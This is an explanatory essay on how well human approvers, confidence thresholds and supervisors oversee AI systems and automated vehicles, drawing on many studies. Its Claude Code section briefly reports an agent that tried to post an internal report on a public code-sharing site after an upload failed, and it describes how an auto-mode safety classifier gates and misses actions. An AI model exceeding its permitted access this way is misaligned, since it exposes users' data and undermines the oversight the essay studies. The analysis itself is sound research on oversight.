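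Accepting a bad suggestion wasn't always careless. Participants in the first experiment knew that the detour was at least as safe as the planned road. A wrong acceptance sent the convoy on a needless detour, but a wrong refusal kept it heading towards a real threat, so participants who were unsure had good reason to accept. An experimenter who counts every wrong acceptance as automation bias will overestimate how often people failed to check.

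The decision times also understate the delay that approval would cause in the field. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge each suggestion, or the convoy would stay on its planned road. They always acknowledged in time, and the simulation then paused until they decided. A real convoy would have had to stop, or keep driving towards the danger while its supervisor read.

### When an approver improves on the AI

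Someone who accepted everything RoboLeader suggested would have made 12 correct decisions out of 18. All six groups did better than this on average, by between 1.2 and 3.7 decisions. The improvement is the number of bad suggestions people refused minus the number of good ones they refused, so it depends on how often the agent is wrong. An approver adds correct decisions only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

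where e is the agent's error rate, h is the share of bad proposals the approver refuses and f is the share of good proposals the approver refuses. The best group in the convoy study refused 81 percent of bad suggestions and 9 percent of good ones, so it would improve on any agent that was wrong more than about 10 percent of the time. The group in the second experiment that saw no reasons would need an agent that was wrong more than 27 percent of the time. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, which left plenty of room for improvement. If it had been wrong 5 percent of the time and people had refused at the same rates, both groups would have done worse than someone who simply accepted everything.

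People would probably refuse a reliable agent less often, which would reduce f but might also reduce h. The formula also weights both mistakes equally. If wrongly accepting is 100 times as harmful as wrongly refusing, the best group is worth having even when the agent is wrong only about once in 900 decisions. An approver may therefore lower accuracy and still be worth having if the errors they prevent are serious enough.

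*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across many kinds of human-AI collaboration. This meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covered 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them led to losses on decision-making tasks but showed more promise on tasks that involved creating content, such as writing. Combinations did better when the human alone outperformed the AI alone. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the better the AI is, the more likely a person is to be wrong when they overrule it.

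The benchmark is demanding. If a human is right 70 percent of the time, an AI 80 percent and the two together 76 percent, this counts as a loss because the AI does better alone, even though it has helped the human. An organisation that can't use the AI alone, for legal reasons for example, may still value the gain of six percentage points over the human alone.

These results are also dated. The search covered January 2020 to June 2023, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. AI has improved greatly since then, so it probably outperforms people on more of these tasks now. Adding a person tended to reduce accuracy on tasks where AI outperformed people.

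Later work shows that losses aren't inevitable. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. But those groups pooled separate judgements, whereas an approver usually sees the AI's answer before forming their own.

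### Permission prompts in software agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a much larger example of approval. It edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and for a long time it asked permission by default before each edit or command. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

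Experienced users often stop approving individual actions and supervise the agent instead. According to the wiki jc-aiwiki's summary of a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let everything through automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. They do this when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Some may have wanted to work this way from the start. In the study, which the Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic warns that part of the change may come from people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

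Others keep the prompts but write rules to avoid most of them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Software agents may therefore take many actions without human approval, even at companies that require it.

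### Safe proposals or unread ones

An approval rate of 97 percent can't by itself show whether nearly all the proposals are safe or nobody is reading them. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, and two programmers each refuse 3 percent of safe commands. One catches 90 percent of the dangerous commands and the other 14 percent. The careful programmer approves 96.91 percent of all commands and the careless one 96.99 percent, a difference that random variation would hide in any real log.

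Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. This is good evidence that people often approve without reading, or without understanding what they read.

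The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Habit may explain the decline, but people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Testers missed about 83 percent even at the beginning, so fatigue can't be the main problem and more breaks wouldn't solve it. They may not have recognised the danger, or they may not have cared much because the test environment held none of their own work. Programmers might look harder at a command that could delete their own projects.

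Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users know what they wanted, so they can judge a plan against it, while judging a shell command takes technical knowledge and attention to detail. Many of the rejected plans were probably safe ones that the user didn't like, so 39 percent is not a rate of caught errors. It does show that people refuse when they can judge what they are asked to approve. An approver is likely to be more useful reviewing the plan than reviewing each command, although a good plan can still include a destructive command that someone or something else has to catch.

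The convoy study suggests that decision time is an unreliable way to spot careless approvals. In the first experiment, people who saw no reasons took about 7.5 seconds when they correctly refused a bad suggestion and 8.0 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. In the second, wrong decisions took longer than right ones overall, perhaps because people struggled to put the information together. An approval after half a second is still suspicious, but one after 12 seconds may come from someone who is confused. Asking people whether they like the system doesn't help either. In the first experiment, the participants who saw RoboLeader's reasons without being told how old those reasons were made the most correct decisions and gave it the lowest ratings for usability and trust.

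Planted errors work better than any of these signals because the tester knows the right answer. But they need to resemble real errors and be rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them.

### An automatic check in place of the approver

Anthropic responded to these results by moving the human. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have used "auto mode" unless the user had chosen another default. In auto mode, software decides whether an action may go ahead:

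1. Actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check by the classifier.
2. For most other actions, an AI classifier makes a quick decision to allow or block. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it blocks the action, the classifier looks again and reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
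5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the human.

In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. A check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do.

An action goes ahead if either the quick decision or the slower one allows it. This is the parallel rule from the error arithmetic, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. In Anthropic's measurements, adding the slower decision cut false alarms from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent on 10,000 real actions. It also raised misses from 6.6 percent to 17 percent on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because that second sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

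Adding human review back on top of the automatic check would have made little difference in the study with planted commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, about 5 percent. They would have caught about 16 if the two had made independent mistakes, so the testers and the software tended to miss the same commands.

Auto mode also seems to be faster and safer than typical manual approval in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Among its business customers, auto mode users also completed about 25 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the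 kind of work they did, and Anthropic has an interest in the product doing well.

Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Few users seem to review that carefully, but someone about to change a live database could spend ten minutes checking the change without slowing the work much.

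The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because the agent's explanations might persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's wishes. In the convoy study, by contrast, reasons helped people catch mistakes, perhaps because the participants could check them against their commander's messages. An approver who has nothing to compare an explanation with can only judge how convincing it sounds, so a designer who adds explanations to an approval screen should also show evidence from another source.

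In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. The software has to guess what the user meant, but the user could settle the question in a few seconds.

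## Splitting the work and handing over doubtful cases

An approver sees every proposal, including the many that don't need human review. A system that sends only some cases to a person can be much faster, provided it sends the right ones. Designers can decide in advance which tasks or conditions require a human, set a confidence level below which the AI must hand the case over, or let software learn from results whether a person or the AI should handle each case.

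### The person decides and the robot walks

Small robots already deliver parcels and food along pavements, mostly under remote human control. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation*, divided the work of a simulated four-legged robot into three layers: making high-level decisions, finding a way round obstacles, and moving the legs. The AI handles the two lower layers. At decision points along the route, a person looks at the next stretch and either takes control, for instance near children, or chooses which AI models should handle it. For example, one walking model specialises in stairs, and one navigation model specialises in avoiding pedestrians.

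The simulation compared four versions on a 1,200-metre route with uneven ground, obstacles and pedestrians:

| Who controls the robot | Human control time | Takeovers | Collisions | Restarts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steers | 1,189 s | 14 | 15 | 4 | 0.76 m/s |
| Shared, with specialised walking models | 190 s | 67 | 20 | 27 | 0.96 m/s |
| Shared, with one general walking model | 188 s | 32 | 32 | 58 | 1.01 m/s |
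| AI alone | 0 s | 0 | 49 | 66 | 0.98 m/s |

An AI model moves the legs even when the human steers. The better shared version needed about a sixth as much human control time as full human steering and had five more collisions. Compared with AI alone, the shared version took about 6.5 seconds of human control for each collision avoided. Full human steering took another 200 seconds for each further collision avoided.

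The two shared versions used almost the same amount of human time, but one had far fewer collisions and restarts. Wu and colleagues found that walking models trained on one kind of ground mostly did better on that ground than a general model, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, people helped by picking the right model as well as by steering. The better version also had twice as many takeovers, which may explain some of the difference too.

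These are single figures with no measure of how much they vary between runs. The control time may also leave out the seconds a person spends studying each decision point, and someone has to be available at each point.

A fixed split is easy to explain and audit, but it treats every case in a category alike. For example, if the human handles all stairs and the robot handles all flat pavement, the human has to take over for two shallow steps, while the robot gets no help with a cable lying across the pavement.

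### When a question is worth its cost

A confidence threshold sorts individual cases, and Chow's rule shows where to set it. C. K. Chow worked out the rule to determine when a machine that reads printed characters should reject an unclear one instead of guessing.

Let p be the AI's chance of being right, h the human's chance of being wrong, L the cost of an error and a the cost of asking. Then:

expected cost if the AI decides = (1 − p) × L

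expected cost if the human decides = a + h × L

The AI should hand the case over when the first cost is higher. Dividing both by L and rearranging gives:

hand over if p < 1 − h − a ÷ L

On a grassy road in the minefield, a fresh human is wrong 20 percent of the time and needs 30 minutes. If the people behind the vehicle would accept a delay of 600 minutes to avoid one wrong label, the threshold is 1 − 0.20 − 30 ÷ 600 = 75 percent, which is also the threshold in Singh and Szajnfarber's simulation. When the AI is 70 percent sure, trusting it is equivalent to an average delay of 0.30 × 600 = 180 minutes, compared with 30 + 0.20 × 600 = 150 minutes for asking the human. When the AI is 80 percent sure, the figure for trusting it falls to 120 minutes, while the figure for asking stays at 150.

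If a wrong label wasted only 60 minutes, the threshold would be 30 percent and the AI would never ask, because a classifier choosing between two labels is always at least 50 percent sure of the one it picks. The threshold would also fall, from 75 to 70 percent, if a busy expert took an hour to answer.

The threshold also depends on how good the human is at the particular kind of case. The table applies the rule to each terrain, assuming that the AI's confidence is spread evenly over its range:

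| Terrain | Fresh human is right | Threshold by Chow's rule | AI's confidence | Handed over by Chow's rule | Handed over at a flat 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grassy | 80% | 75% | 65–75% | 100% | 100% |
| Rocky | 77.5% | 72.5% | 55–75% | 88% | 100% |
| Wooded | 70% | 65% | 55–75% | 50% | 100% |
| Swampy | 67.5% | 62.5% | 60–70% | 25% | 100% |
| Sandy | 75% | 70% | 80–85% | 0% | 0% |

If the terrains are equally common, separate thresholds reduce the human review rate from 80 percent to about 53 percent. This saves about eight minutes of human work per road and raises the share of wrong labels by about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the saving comes from woodland and swamp, where the human is little better than the AI.

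In practice, h should be the human's error rate on the cases the AI hands over, which is probably higher than their average because some cases are hard for everyone. If the human is wrong on 30 percent of the doubtful grassy roads, the threshold there falls from 75 to 65 percent. The formula also weights all errors equally. A missed mine is worse than a needless detour, so a designer would require more confidence for "clear" than for "not clear". If a false alarm causes only a 20-minute detour, a 30-minute check for one is never worthwhile.

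### What each further question buys

A graph of the share of wrong final decisions against the human review rate starts at the AI's error rate, where the AI decides everything, and ends at the human's, where the human decides everything. If the system chooses cases for review at random, the graph is a straight line. If it hands over the least certain cases first, the curve drops steeply and then flattens, because later questions concern cases the AI would probably have got right. The curve can even rise towards the right if the human is worse than the AI on the easy cases. Under Chow's rule, the system stops asking the human when 100 more questions would prevent fewer than 100 × a ÷ L errors, which is five in the grassy example.

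*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports points on such a curve for CARE, a method that keeps the error rate below a chosen target. In one test, a simulation that needed little computation predicted whether a car would come within a second of a collision. A more detailed simulation took the place of the human and was assumed to be always right.

| Target error rate | Share sent to the "human" | Wrong final decisions | Extra questions per error avoided, compared with the row above |
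|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.4% | 7.51% | |
| 7.5% | 18.1% | 6.06% | 4 |
| 5% | 26.6% | 4.36% | 5 |
| 3% | 37.7% | 3.00% | 8 |
| 1% | 74.6% | 0.70% | 16 |

If an error is ten times as bad as a question, lowering the target from 5 percent to 3 percent is worthwhile, but lowering it further to 1 percent is not.

### How CARE sets its thresholds

Chow's rule needs the AI's real chance of being right, and the AI's stated confidence may be a poor guide to it. CARE (short for "calibrated adaptive rectification and escalation") therefore works out its thresholds from cases that a human has already answered:

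1. The AI gives an answer and a confidence.
2. A second model corrects both. It learns from the human's earlier answers where the AI tends to go wrong, and applies what it has learned to similar cases. If the AI misjudged pedestrians at one junction, the correction also affects junctions like it.
3. CARE keeps several versions of the corrected model. Each version learns without one group of the human-answered cases and then takes a test on a case from that group. It scores zero if it is right and its own confidence if it is wrong, so confident mistakes score highest.
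4. CARE weights these scores, because the human's cases are not a random sample. A case that had little chance of reaching the human counts for more.
5. For a new case, CARE looks at the versions that agree with the current answer and sets the threshold near the top of their scores. It adds a margin if the main model is more confident about the new case than those versions are.
6. If the corrected confidence is above the threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise the human decides, and their answer helps to improve later corrections and thresholds.

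Suppose the target is 5 percent and there are 200 versions with equal weights. CARE works with half the target, because the proof for this kind of test can lose a factor of two, so at most five of the 200 scores may lie above the threshold. Eight versions got their test case wrong, with confidences of 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 80, 85 and 90 percent. If all 200 agree on the new case, the threshold is 70 percent before any margin, since five mistakes lie above it. Each version that disagrees uses up one of the five places. If two versions that passed their own tests disagree, the threshold rises to 75 percent. If six disagree, no confidence is high enough and the human decides. (The experiments used only 5 to 24 versions.)

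On the robot-instruction task, a small AI model was given an image and an instruction and judged whether a robot should carry it out at once. The 1,437 cases tested physical limits, ambiguous wording and whether the robot was capable of the task. With a target error rate of 5 percent, CARE sent 50.8 percent of cases to the human, and 4.76 percent of the final decisions were wrong. CARE saves questions by using each human answer both to correct the AI and to set the threshold. A method that used separate answers for these two steps sent 95.3 percent of cases to the human, and one that only put a threshold on the AI's original confidence sent 90.5 percent.

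The 4.76 percent error rate is a share of all decisions, including those the human made, which were all counted as correct. The errors were therefore all among the 49.2 percent of cases the robot decided alone, and it got nearly one in ten of those wrong, about twice the overall rate. If the human were also wrong on 5 percent of the cases they received, the overall error rate would rise to about 7.3 percent, well above the target.

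The guarantee covers the average error over all cases, so it can hold even if the system does badly on one kind of case. For example, if a tenth of roads are swampy and the system is wrong on 30 percent of them, its overall error rate is still 5 percent if it is wrong on about 2 percent of the rest. Zhang and colleagues divided the driving test's scenarios into six groups and found no such gap, with error rates between 3.0 and 4.5 percent in each. CARE referred roughly half of the scenarios in the two most dangerous groups and about a tenth in the two easiest, so it had learned something like a split by condition.

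The experiments also used approximations that the proof doesn't cover. On a hate-speech task with eight AI models, average errors ranged from 3.71 to 5.31 percent, so the method doesn't always stay below the same 5 percent target.

### Letting software learn who should have control

CARE learns when to ask a human about a case, while other software learns who should control a task already under way. In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) trained a "manager" to choose between a human and an AI driver at a simulated crossroads. Their 2022 and 2023 managers chose again at every step. In the 2024 version, the chosen driver keeps control until the car goes too fast or gets too close to another vehicle. The manager then chooses again, and may keep the same driver. Training rewarded the manager for reaching the destination and penalized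 it for each broken limit, with the largest penalty for a collision.

Both drivers were computer programs with imperfect vision. When one made no mistakes, the manager learned to rely on it. The team did better than either driver alone when the two had different weaknesses. In one test, the "human" saw poorly in the dark outside the headlights and the AI tended to overlook cars of a certain colour. The managed team's success rate was over 54 percent higher than the better driver's on right turns, and over 175 percent higher on left turns. However, the simulated human could take the wheel instantly, which a real driver can't do safely.

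Purdue's method for the minefield also learned from results, but neither system tracked how the division of work affected the person. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a simulation of software development and manufacturing. HAAS first applies an organisation's rules, such as "a human must check the AI's work on quality inspection". Within those limits, a learning program assigns each piece of work to the human, the AI, or one of three mixtures of the two. Its reward combines quality, speed, cost and the human's well-being.

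The simulated human gets tired with work and recovers with rest. Skill falls by 0.003 per work cycle if the AI has done more than 80 percent of the work for at least three cycles in a row. The simulation compared five levels of strictness, with fatigue on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rules | Software: cost per feature | Software: fatigue | Manufacturing: cost per batch | Manufacturing: fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
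| None | €161 | 0.73 | €147 | 0.93 |
| Light | €162 | 0.74 | €145 | 0.91 |
| Moderate | €185 | 0.74 | €151 | 0.89 |
| Strong | €199 | 0.76 | €139 | 0.84 |
| Very strong | €244 | 0.96 | €145 | 0.89 |

Requiring more human checks raised costs in software, but strong rules lowered both cost and fatigue in manufacturing. Part of the reason may be that the HAAS formula for supervised work reduces the human's share of a task once fatigue passes 0.65, to as little as 10 percent. A tired supervisor in HAAS therefore checks less and gets some relief, but a factory that relied on those checks might see more defects.

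The best level of rules also changed with the job and the length of the run. Having no rules was best in four of the eight scenarios, and strong rules were best in the other four. When the standard scenarios ran for 16 cycles instead of eight, moderate rules became slightly cheaper than none in both industries.

AI alone was faster than any mixture of human and AI work. In software it took 16.6 hours per cycle, compared with 23.1 for the best learned mixture and 42.1 for the human alone, but it left the human with no practice. The simulation can't show how much harm that lost practice would do. When Pelechano and colleagues removed skill loss from the model, the results over eight cycles didn't change. Skill loss was set at 0.003 per cycle, so the total could not exceed 0.024. In the software runs with moderate rules, the AI also did only about 71 percent of the work on average, which is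 below the level at which skill starts to fall. HAAS used no real people, and its rates of fatigue and skill loss are plausible guesses. A serious test would need a much longer run and a measured rate of skill loss.

Skill loss could also be a problem when a threshold decides which cases go to a human. On a set of workplace videos, CARE's review rate fell from about 25 percent early on to about 7 percent at the end as the AI improved. The human then has fewer cases to learn from, and those that remain are the hardest.

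### An AI that is wrong and sure of itself

An AI that is wrong but confident doesn't hand the case to a person. If its confidence on grassy roads is 80 percent but it is right only 60 percent of the time, trusting its label loses an average of 0.40 × 600 = 240 minutes per road. Asking a person would have taken 150 minutes, so the system loses an extra 90 minutes per road on average. A human approver would have had a chance to notice the error.

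Confidence can also mislead when a person and an AI both judge every case and the more confident answer wins. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*. They had 100 participants and analysed results from 80, after excluding those who did poorly or gave nearly identical confidence ratings throughout. In each of 100 trials, a participant steered two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which responded with less delay. The participant rated their confidence from 1 to 4, then saw the AI's answer and confidence rating, and could change their mind.

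The AI was right 70 percent of the time by design, and the task's difficulty adjusted to keep people near the same level. One group worked with an AI whose confidence ratings came from earlier participants who tended to be more confident when they were right. The other group's AI used ratings from earlier participants whose confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

When the more confident answer was used, the pairs were right 74.95 percent of the time with the informative AI and 70.47 percent with the uninformative one. The AI alone was right 70 percent of the time, so poor confidence ratings removed nearly all of the gain from pairing.

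With the informative AI, the rule was also more accurate than leaving the final choice to the human (64.28 versus 60.24 percent). These lower figures seem to cover only the trials where the human and the AI disagreed. If each was independently right 70 percent of the time, both would be right on 49 percent of trials and they would disagree on 42 percent. Being right on 64.28 percent of the disagreements would then give about 76 percent accuracy overall, close to the reported result.

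People who could change their answers were misled too. With the informative AI, 42.5 percent of changes went from wrong to right and 11.0 percent from right to wrong. With the uninformative AI, the figures were 28.4 and 25.6 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues also combined the uninformative AI's answers with those of all the participants, and found that the better member of each pair did slightly better alone than the pair did under the rule. The evidence that combining the answers hurt performance is weak, though. The paper reports the difference as highly significant, but with its test statistic of 1.15, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 25 percent of the time.

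### Correcting the confidence

One reply is that a tester can measure and correct calibration. The tester collects cases with known answers, compares the AI's stated confidence with how often it was right, and replaces the stated figure with the actual one. The overconfident AI's "80 percent" then counts as 60 percent, so the system hands those roads to a person. Estimating that 60 percent to within five points takes about 370 cases in which the AI's stated confidence was 80 percent.

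Such rescaling corrects an AI that is consistently overconfident. It can't help much if the AI is equally confident when right and when wrong, which was nearly true of the uninformative AI in the robot study. If an AI gives every answer 80 percent confidence and 60 percent of the answers are right, rescaling changes every figure to 60 percent, and the system must hand over all the answers or none.

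CARE can do better because it also uses the content of each case. On the workplace videos, Zhang and colleagues compared two measures of the AI's confidence. When asked directly for its confidence, the AI gave overconfident figures that were a poor guide to which answers were right. Figures calculated from its answer probabilities were more useful. When the target was 2.5 percent, switching to the poorer measure raised the review rate of an ordinary threshold by 28 percentage points but changed CARE's by less than one point. Measured correction can therefore make up for bad confidence figures, at least while new cases resemble the old ones.

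That condition is part of CARE's proof, which assumes that every case comes independently from the same population. The driving test met it because Zhang and colleagues put the scenarios in random order, so late ones resembled early ones. In a minefield, later cases may differ from earlier ones. If the enemy starts using a plastic mine that looks like a stone, the AI's "clear" labels will still look reliable based on the old human answers. The AI therefore doesn't ask about the new mines and gets no new answers to correct it.

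A system can look for such changes by sending the human a random sample of confident cases. CARE can request extra answers for learning, but in the experiments it requested answers only for cases below the safety threshold. Suppose the new mine raises the error rate among confident labels from 2 to 20 percent, and a human checks a random ten of the next 200. The human has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one error, but about 38 wrong labels go through unchecked. A single error wouldn't prove that anything had changed, since ten checks at the old rate would find at least one 18 percent of the time.

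A fixed rule can cover part of this gap. If the terrain, the camera or the type of mine is missing from the AI's test data, the human labels the road however confident the AI is. The rule works only if somebody notices that conditions have changed.

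## The human watches a running system and takes over

A supervisor can step in without being asked, and so has a chance to catch errors in cases the AI was confident about and never referred to a human. The system doesn't wait for the supervisor, so supervision adds almost no delay in normal operation. It still takes a person's time, because each hour of driving needs an hour of supervision.

The risk is concentrated in the rare moments when the system fails:

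rate of harm = rate of dangerous failures × chance that the human doesn't correct them in time

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 km and its driver corrects 90 percent of them, so one gets through every 100,000 km. A better version makes a mistake only every 100,000 km, but the driver has relaxed and corrects half, so one gets through every 200,000 km. The car has improved tenfold, but the car and driver together are only twice as safe. This calculation leaves out the harm supervisors can cause by stepping in when the system was doing well.

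### Five steps at 30 metres per second

A takeover has several steps, and the car keeps moving during all of them. The table splits a three-second takeover into plausible parts for a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h):

| Step | What the driver does | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears an alarm or senses that something is wrong | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Look | Turns from a phone or the dashboard to the road | 0.5 s | 15 m |
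| Understand | Works out that the car ahead has stopped | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Decide | Chooses between braking and changing lanes | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Act | Moves a foot to the brake and presses it | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Total | | 3.0 s | 90 m |

The takeover succeeds only if this total is shorter than the time available, which runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment when acting still helps. Under hard braking at 8 m/s², the car takes another 56 metres to stop, so the alarm has to sound at least 146 metres before the obstacle, which is 4.9 seconds away at the car's speed.

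If the alarm sounds four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, only 30 metres are left for braking when the driver takes over, and the car hits the obstacle at about 74 km/h. A driver who took over in two seconds would stop with nearly four metres to spare. If no alarm sounds, there is no upper limit on how long the driver takes to notice the obstacle, and a driver who is looking elsewhere may never notice it.

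A system can give the average driver enough time to take over safely and still fail regularly because some drivers are much slower. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution (which has a long tail of slow times) with a mean of three seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, a five-second limit would be too short for about one driver in eleven.

### Fast takeovers and good ones

For years, researchers mostly measured how soon drivers touched the wheel or the pedals. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019 and found an average of 2.5 to 3 seconds. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a phone. A driver whose car fails for the first time in a year is more like the slower participants than the practised ones.

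Drivers can still drive badly after taking over from an automated system. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues compared takeover warnings of five and seven seconds. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control before their steering settled, enough time to travel more than a kilometre at 30 m/s.

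Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied the driver's decision separately from the handling of the car. They first asked 315 people to rate, from −10 to 10, what they would gain or lose from each combination of a car's suggestion and a driver's choice. Following a correct suggestion to avoid another vehicle scored 5.57 on average, and failing to avoid it scored −3.96. Driving on after a correct suggestion that there was no need to avoid anything scored 2.77, and avoiding anyway scored 0.25.

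The best choice then depends on how accurate the car is. Suppose it says there is no need to avoid anything:

| Accuracy of the car | Value of driving on | Value of avoiding anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 2.77 − 0.1 × 3.96 = 2.10 | 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.6 × 2.77 − 0.4 × 3.96 = 0.08 | 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 5.57 = 2.38 |

Given their own values, drivers should accept this reassurance from the more accurate car and ignore it from the less accurate one, with the threshold at about 79 percent accuracy. Drivers can't do this calculation at a junction, but with enough time they might reach the same answer by judgement.

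Two groups of 54 people then made such decisions in a driving simulator, about collisions, overtaking and choice of route. The less time they had, the further they fell short of the best possible score:

| Time to decide | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 48.8% |
| 1.5 s | 38.4% |
| 2.5 s | 24.4% |
| No limit (people took 3.5 s on average) | 15.4% |

The three-second takeover in the earlier example leaves 1.5 seconds to understand and decide, so it corresponds to the 38 percent row. Hurried participants relied on shortcuts, following the car's suggestion more often when a collision threatened and choosing the cautious option more often when overtaking or picking a route.

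The last row comes from a different group, whose simulated cars ranged from 60 to 99 percent accurate. The other rows all used a car described as 90 percent accurate, so part of the difference may come from the set-up. The test was also easier than a real takeover because participants pressed a key instead of steering, had practised meeting the time limit, and knew a decision was coming.

Zhang and colleagues also tried sounding an alarm only when they expected people to decide badly. Participants reached 79 percent of the best possible score, compared with 40.5 percent when the alarm sounded every time and 29 percent with no alarm. But their rate of correct decisions was only 4.3 percent higher than with the alarm that always sounded, and the trial had eight participants. Selective alarms need a larger trial before they are installed.

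### What watching does to the watcher

Supervisors can become less alert when they have no decisions to make. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, after British radar operators had been missing submarines. His volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second. Psychologists call this drop the *vigilance decrement*. Later researchers found that such watching is tiring and stressful, so a supervisor who appears to be doing nothing may be working hard and still getting worse at the task.

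Watchers also lose *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver who looks up may see a van at once but take longer to learn that it has been drifting towards the lane for ten seconds, which someone who had been steering would already know. This is why the "understand" step can take so long. A louder alarm may not help much, because it shortens only the "notice" step.

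One possible remedy is to give the watcher something to decide. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) tested two levels of automation in an unmanned ground vehicle carrying supplies. At the lower level, the vehicle sent the operator takeover requests. At the higher level, it drove without operator input. A drone flew ahead of the vehicle, and its pictures either matched or contradicted the vehicle's sensors. Thirty-three people watched video simulations of these trips while eye-tracking glasses recorded their gaze.

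Participants felt significantly more responsible for the vehicle when it sent them requests, and reported no matching rise in mental workload. This is encouraging because people who feel responsible may watch more carefully, though they may still miss failures.

When the drone contradicted the vehicle, people were more likely to take manual control, and they did not take significantly longer to decide. The extra interventions were not necessarily right, because the drone films the road before the vehicle gets there and its pictures can be out of date. If it flies 600 metres ahead of a vehicle moving at 5 m/s, the vehicle reaches each spot two minutes after the drone filmed it. A person standing in the road may have left by then, or a truck may have arrived. Andersson and Othman recommend showing operators how old the drone's view is and letting them replay it. Judging by the convoy experiments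 with RoboLeader, operators would probably need training to use an age display well.

People who drove often or had a strong sense of direction took longer to decide, and trusted their own judgement more when the two sources disagreed. People who played video games reported less mental workload and tended to be faster. The experiment had only 33 participants, so these patterns are worth studying further but are a poor basis for choosing operators.

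### Stepping in too soon

A supervisor who has noticed a problem must still judge whether the system will solve it unaided. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnel networks. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics and five were experienced. Each person saw the same recording of the robot and could step in once per network by marking a place on the map for it to go. A simulation then showed how much ground the robot would have covered as a result.

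Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to free itself. The robot covered significantly more ground after the experienced and intermediate groups stepped in than it did alone, but not after novices did, and some novices made things worse. Novices still rated their confidence about as high as the experienced group did (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), while the intermediate group rated theirs at only 4.2. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they should be given control.

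On one of the four maps, the robot alone did better than the humans. It made no obvious error until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed. This kind of error is harder to spot than a robot stuck against a wall, because a robot driving smoothly in the wrong direction still looks like it is working.

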